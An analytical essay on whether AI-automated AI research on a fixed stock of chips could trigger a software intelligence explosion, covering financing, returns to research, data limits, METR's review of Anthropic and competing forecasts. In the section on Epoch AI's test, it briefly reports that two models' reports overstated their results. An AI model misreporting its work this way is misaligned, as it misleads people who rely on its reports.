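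Laboratories don't need to pay for everything in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans behind a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest protected loan and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. This small difference suggests that they were fairly confident in Anthropic itself. However, Epoch AI projected that data-centre spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. The expansion would then depend more on lenders, who could lose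 confidence quickly.

Better chips would only partly offset the effect of a spending slowdown on training compute. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, they alone would take four years to deliver the growth in training compute that now takes one.

Software progress could make up for more of the slowdown in compute growth. Training compute now grows fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, so effective compute grows 50-fold. If compute grew only as fast as chips improve and software progress stayed the same, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, where software progress is twofold a year, growth in effective compute would drop from tenfold to threefold. But software progress would probably slow as well, because it depends partly on experiments that need compute. A commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if laboratories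 stopped adding both chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after two or three years.

Colossus 2 has about 190,000 times the computing power of an eight-H100 server. That gap more than doubles each year, because the largest site has been growing 3.3-fold a year while the computing power a fixed budget can buy grows 1.49-fold. If spending on the largest sites levelled off, the gap would stop widening, but a small group with one such server would still be at least 190,000 times behind. A group with a few million dollars can rent hundreds of chips within days when a cloud company has some to spare, which is quicker than building a cluster. In 2026 the laboratories' demand for chips helped push rental prices up by about 30%.

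## AI that does AI research on a fixed stock of chips

If spending on data centres levelled off, most further progress would have to come from better software. Software progress has depended on human researchers, but AI systems now do part of their work. If AI systems improved AI software, the same chips could run a larger or more capable team of AI researchers, which could improve the software again. If this cycle made progress accelerate while the stock of chips hardly grew, it would be a software intelligence explosion.

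The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an intelligence explosion was certain once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research. Forecasters disagree about this more than about any other question about AI progress, mostly because they disagree about which input would run short.

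### Why progress speeds up or fades

Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each improvement also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual way to measure the balance between these two effects:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

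The inputs are human researchers, AI systems that do research, and the chips that run experiments. If these inputs double while software becomes four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of inputs, so r is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the amount of research the same chips can do. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the research also goes twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

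| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 510 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The change is gradual when r is close to 1. An r of 0.8 still gives a thousandfold gain in 12 years, which would be fast for almost any other technology.

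When r is above 1, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If r were 2, the tenth doubling would take eight days, but the largest training runs take months. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

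Cunningham and colleagues describe two reasons an acceleration could be short-lived. First, AI might improve only part of the process. If two parts of training use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the total only halves. Second, some improvements are limited. A program that runs at 40% of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.5 times faster by using the chip better.

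People could also be the scarce input, because they would have to do any research tasks that AI cannot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that lets AI researchers run on less compute from progress that lets them do more kinds of work. The first kind lets a laboratory run more copies, but extra copies are little help with tasks that none of them can do.

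### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Even if AI could do every task, it would have to test its ideas on a fixed number of chips, so its progress would depend on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from what AI companies have bought. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ comes from the formula for combining researchers and chips. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and if it is below 1, they cannot.

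Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have used much more compute per employee. In 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu found that compute per employee rose by about 2.6% when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, so they estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, with equal weights on researchers and chips, a hundredfold increase in researchers would make research about 35 times as fast.

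Their second calculation counts experiments instead of FLOP. A researcher who wants to improve a frontier model may need tests close to that model's size, and frontier models have grown much larger. Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The price of each experiment rose faster than pay, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a hundredfold increase in researchers working on the same chips achieves nothing.

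Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second result. The first result is also fragile, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

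In both calculations, progress depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Muon's benefit was visible in a model with 124 million parameters, while the Chinchilla rule made almost no difference at small scale. If most of the remaining ideas are like Muon, a fixed stock of chips can test a great many of them, but if most are like the Chinchilla rule, even brilliant researchers will have to wait for large runs.

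AI could ease the compute limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test using a thousandth of a frontier run's compute could predict the full-size result, the compute for one frontier run would be enough for a thousand tests. A single improvement like this would speed up research but wouldn't change whether it accelerates. For that, small experiments would have to keep getting more informative as the software got better.

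AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and if the stock of chips is fixed, each chip they use is unavailable for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They suggest that laboratories measure the trade-off directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, possibly using AI labour to reduce the cost.

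### Measuring progress as if the chips had not grown

Developers made their past software progress while their training runs were growing, and some improvements, such as the move to transformers, save more compute at larger scales. An r estimated from that history is therefore too high for a period with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory that discovered it early and measured its benefit after years of growth in compute would record a factor of 4, but without that growth the factor would have been closer to 1.1.

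The size of the error depends on how a laboratory measures its progress. In Davidson's main example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods.

| | Actual 2026 model | 2026 methods with 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match it | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
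| Measured gain | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |

The second column gives the figure that matters for an explosion. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, so growing compute has little time to inflate the result. Davidson therefore concludes that the correction is small, but had been more worried in September, writing for Forethought that holding training compute fixed might halve the estimate of r, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

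Even a small correction can change the conclusion when r is close to 1. If research inputs tripled during the year in Davidson's example, the uncorrected gain implies an r of 1.10 and the corrected gain implies an r of 0.83. If the first doubling takes six months, the correction raises the time for a thousandfold gain from about four years to ten. The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence about the real r, but they show why Davidson wants laboratories to publish both measurements.

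Researchers might also be able to do more with a fixed stock of chips than past progress suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods that suit larger scales because they expected to have more compute. If they expected no growth, they would look for methods that worked well on the chips they had, though no one knows how many such methods remain to be found.

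### Four shortages of data

Data could also limit an explosion. In the September essay, Davidson examined four possible shortages and concluded that they would slow progress but would not stop it from accelerating.

The simplest objection is that the supply of training data can't keep growing exponentially. Davidson replies that software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. This is a good answer about the quantity of data, but much of what researchers measure as software progress may come from better data. In Patel and Han's small experiments, about a third of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from newer training recipes and the rest from newer text. If those proportions held for large models and data stopped improving, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.4.

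Davidson's answer therefore depends on AI continuing to improve data after it surpasses the people who now supply that data. Filtering, expert demonstrations and environments built from real software all draw on skills that people already have. To go beyond those skills, AI would have to create better examples itself by thinking for longer or by inventing harder tasks with checkable answers. Davidson thinks this is possible because a difficult problem is often easier to set and check than to solve, and because reinforcement learning already produces some results better than human ones.

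A further problem, which Davidson calls the paradigm tax, comes from AI's need for many examples. Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. An AI that invented a replacement would have no such collection to learn from, so it might be worse at research on its own invention than on the transformer. It could write its own examples, but that would take time and compute.

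Davidson argues that the last two problems lengthen every step by roughly the same proportion. In the table above, each doubling at an r of 1.2 takes 89% as long as the one before. If every doubling took 50% longer, that ratio would stay the same, and a thousandfold gain would take about four and three-quarter years instead of just over three. Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

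The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the handicap stays constant. If each doubling added more than about 12% to the difficulty of getting good data, the acceleration at an r of 1.2 would disappear. This could happen if answers become harder to check as the problems become more advanced. Programs and mathematical proofs would probably be least affected. Judging which research direction is worth a year's work would be affected more, because the evidence arrives late and is hard to score.

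The fourth shortage is of data on jobs outside AI research, since nobody has millions of recorded examples of every occupation. Davidson expects the explosion to produce a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. A thousand people in each job recording their work for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience per job. Learning algorithms also tend to work well on different tasks. AlphaZero's method mastered both chess and Go, though a network trained on one game could not play the other. Companies might refuse to share their records, but Davidson expects competition to wear down their resistance. He expects most work in competitive industries to be automatable within a year.

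Davidson is less confident about the period before AI takes over the research, because a lack of training tasks for the many parts of a researcher's job could make that period significantly longer.

### How well AI does research

Tests of AI as a researcher give very different results depending on whether the task is to choose experiments or to invent a method. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the first skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. An AI model or human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

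That result matters for the compute limit because a researcher who reaches the same conclusion with less than half the FLOP has used judgement in place of some of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence from an Anthropic comparison. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

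Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

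The two results can both be right, because an AI may be excellent at choosing the next test for a clearly stated question and still fail to find an idea that changes the question. Prime Intellect's agents showed the same weakness in the NanoGPT speedrun. New combinations of known methods could sustain an intelligence explosion for a while, though probably not for ten doublings. However, one invention is a very small sample, and models have been improving so quickly that a test from October could be out of date within months.

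### METR's review of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside an AI laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work.

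METR found that the AECI capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Adding recent unreleased models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this important because publicly available models give a less complete picture. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

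METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's argument that Anthropic was then catching up in reinforcement learning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

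If AI really doubled the pace, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

- Models improve through training compute as well as software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
- Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old path, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must grow four- to ninefold.
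- Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic employees informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, close to the last figure, but people often overestimate such gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job and the other half stayed the same, a similar square-root calculation gives a gain of only 2.8 times.

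Cotra's calculation uses a σ of 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two answers. If σ were really near zero, more AI labour could not have doubled progress unless the number of experiments had also grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it did. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew equally, labour would provide 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

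METR's finding is therefore strong evidence that AI helps with research, but much weaker evidence about r when the stock of chips is fixed. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, so the company was adding chips and AI labour at the same time. Testing the software-only case would require a laboratory whose progress kept accelerating after its supply of chips levelled off, and no such laboratory exists.

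### The forecasts and their limits

Cunningham and colleagues give the clearest condition for acceleration that would sustain itself with human labour and compute held constant:

r × (gain in research productivity per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data and means that a 1% rise in effective compute adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation assumes that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. One index point, the difference in score between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must then raise research productivity by at least 15%.

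The measured gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. AI gave engineers little measurable help at that time, and Anthropic employees later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The real figure is probably lower, because the employees' estimate is probably too high and labour is only one input to research. The economists expect the gain per point to rise as AI becomes more useful, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

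Their conclusion depends heavily on the past rate of software progress, and estimates of that rate vary enough to change the answer, even before correcting for growth in training compute. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, with the same growth in inputs, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, which the 9% exceeds. At the 1.9-fold rate from Patel and Han's small models, the threshold would be 26%.

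In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the economists' model to argue that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' own figures suggest that a less than twofold increase would be enough. The shortfall would be as large as Naam claims if AI multiplied productivity by 1.3 to 1.6 instead of by 4. Naam thinks that real research is much harder than the tests AI does well on, that returns diminish sharply, and that even keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects very rapid progress, but no sudden explosion soon.

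Both analyses came out in September, before METR's report. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

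In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel has long argued that models are less useful at work than their test scores suggest because they lack basic abilities to learn, and considers this a more serious obstacle than many AI researchers do.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI able to replace the best AI researchers, probably in 2027 | A deliberate slowdown |
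| Cotra, November | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds | Harder ideas and compute for experiments |
| Patel, November | Superintelligence by 2030 | Poor learning on the job |
| Davidson, November | An explosion remains possible | Compute, with data causing delays |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September | No self-sustaining acceleration yet | Too small a gain in research from each improvement in AI |
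| Naam, September | Rapid progress without an explosion | Diminishing returns and growing costs |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. The AI Futures Project's date is for AI that can replace researchers, while the economists' condition is about the pace of progress. AI could take over the research in 2027 and greatly speed up progress at first, but progress could then slow down if r is below 1. Cotra's one-year figure is a simple extrapolation, and it holds only if the speed-up keeps compounding as new ideas become harder to find.

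Progress could also accelerate in some fields and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid improvement in programming, mathematics and other easily checked work is more likely in the near term than rapid improvement across all work. The forecasts of superintelligence depend on the improvement spreading beyond easily checked work.

A fixed stock of chips is a simplification, because better models bring laboratories revenue that pays for more chips. This second feedback loop is slower than the software loop, since data centres and chip factories take years to build, but it would ease the compute limit if the software loop failed to sustain itself.

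### Who can use the most researchers

Automated research would give a small group help that it could not afford to hire. A single eight-chip server could run agent experiments like Prime Intellect's. If AI judgement can replace experiments, as *TasteVal* suggests for some tasks, each FLOP on that server becomes more useful. A small group might then test an unusual idea that a large laboratory had ignored, such as a learning algorithm closer to the brain's.

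The large laboratories get the same benefit on far more hardware. Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. The companies also have stronger models that nobody else can use. If labour can replace experiments, the advantage goes to whoever can run the most AI researchers, and otherwise it goes to whoever can run the most experiments. A small group is at a disadvantage in either case, because both take chips and it has very few.

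A small group's best chance of building superintelligence first would be to make a discovery that needs few experiments and that the laboratories' much larger teams of AI researchers had missed. Automation makes it easier to look for such a discovery, but it also makes the laboratories' search more thorough.

A small group could follow much more easily if the results spread. A thousandfold software gain that worked at every scale would cut the time to train a model like GPT-4 on one server from 200 years to about ten weeks. On a single RTX 4090, it would still take ten years. But companies now have more reason to keep such methods secret. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".
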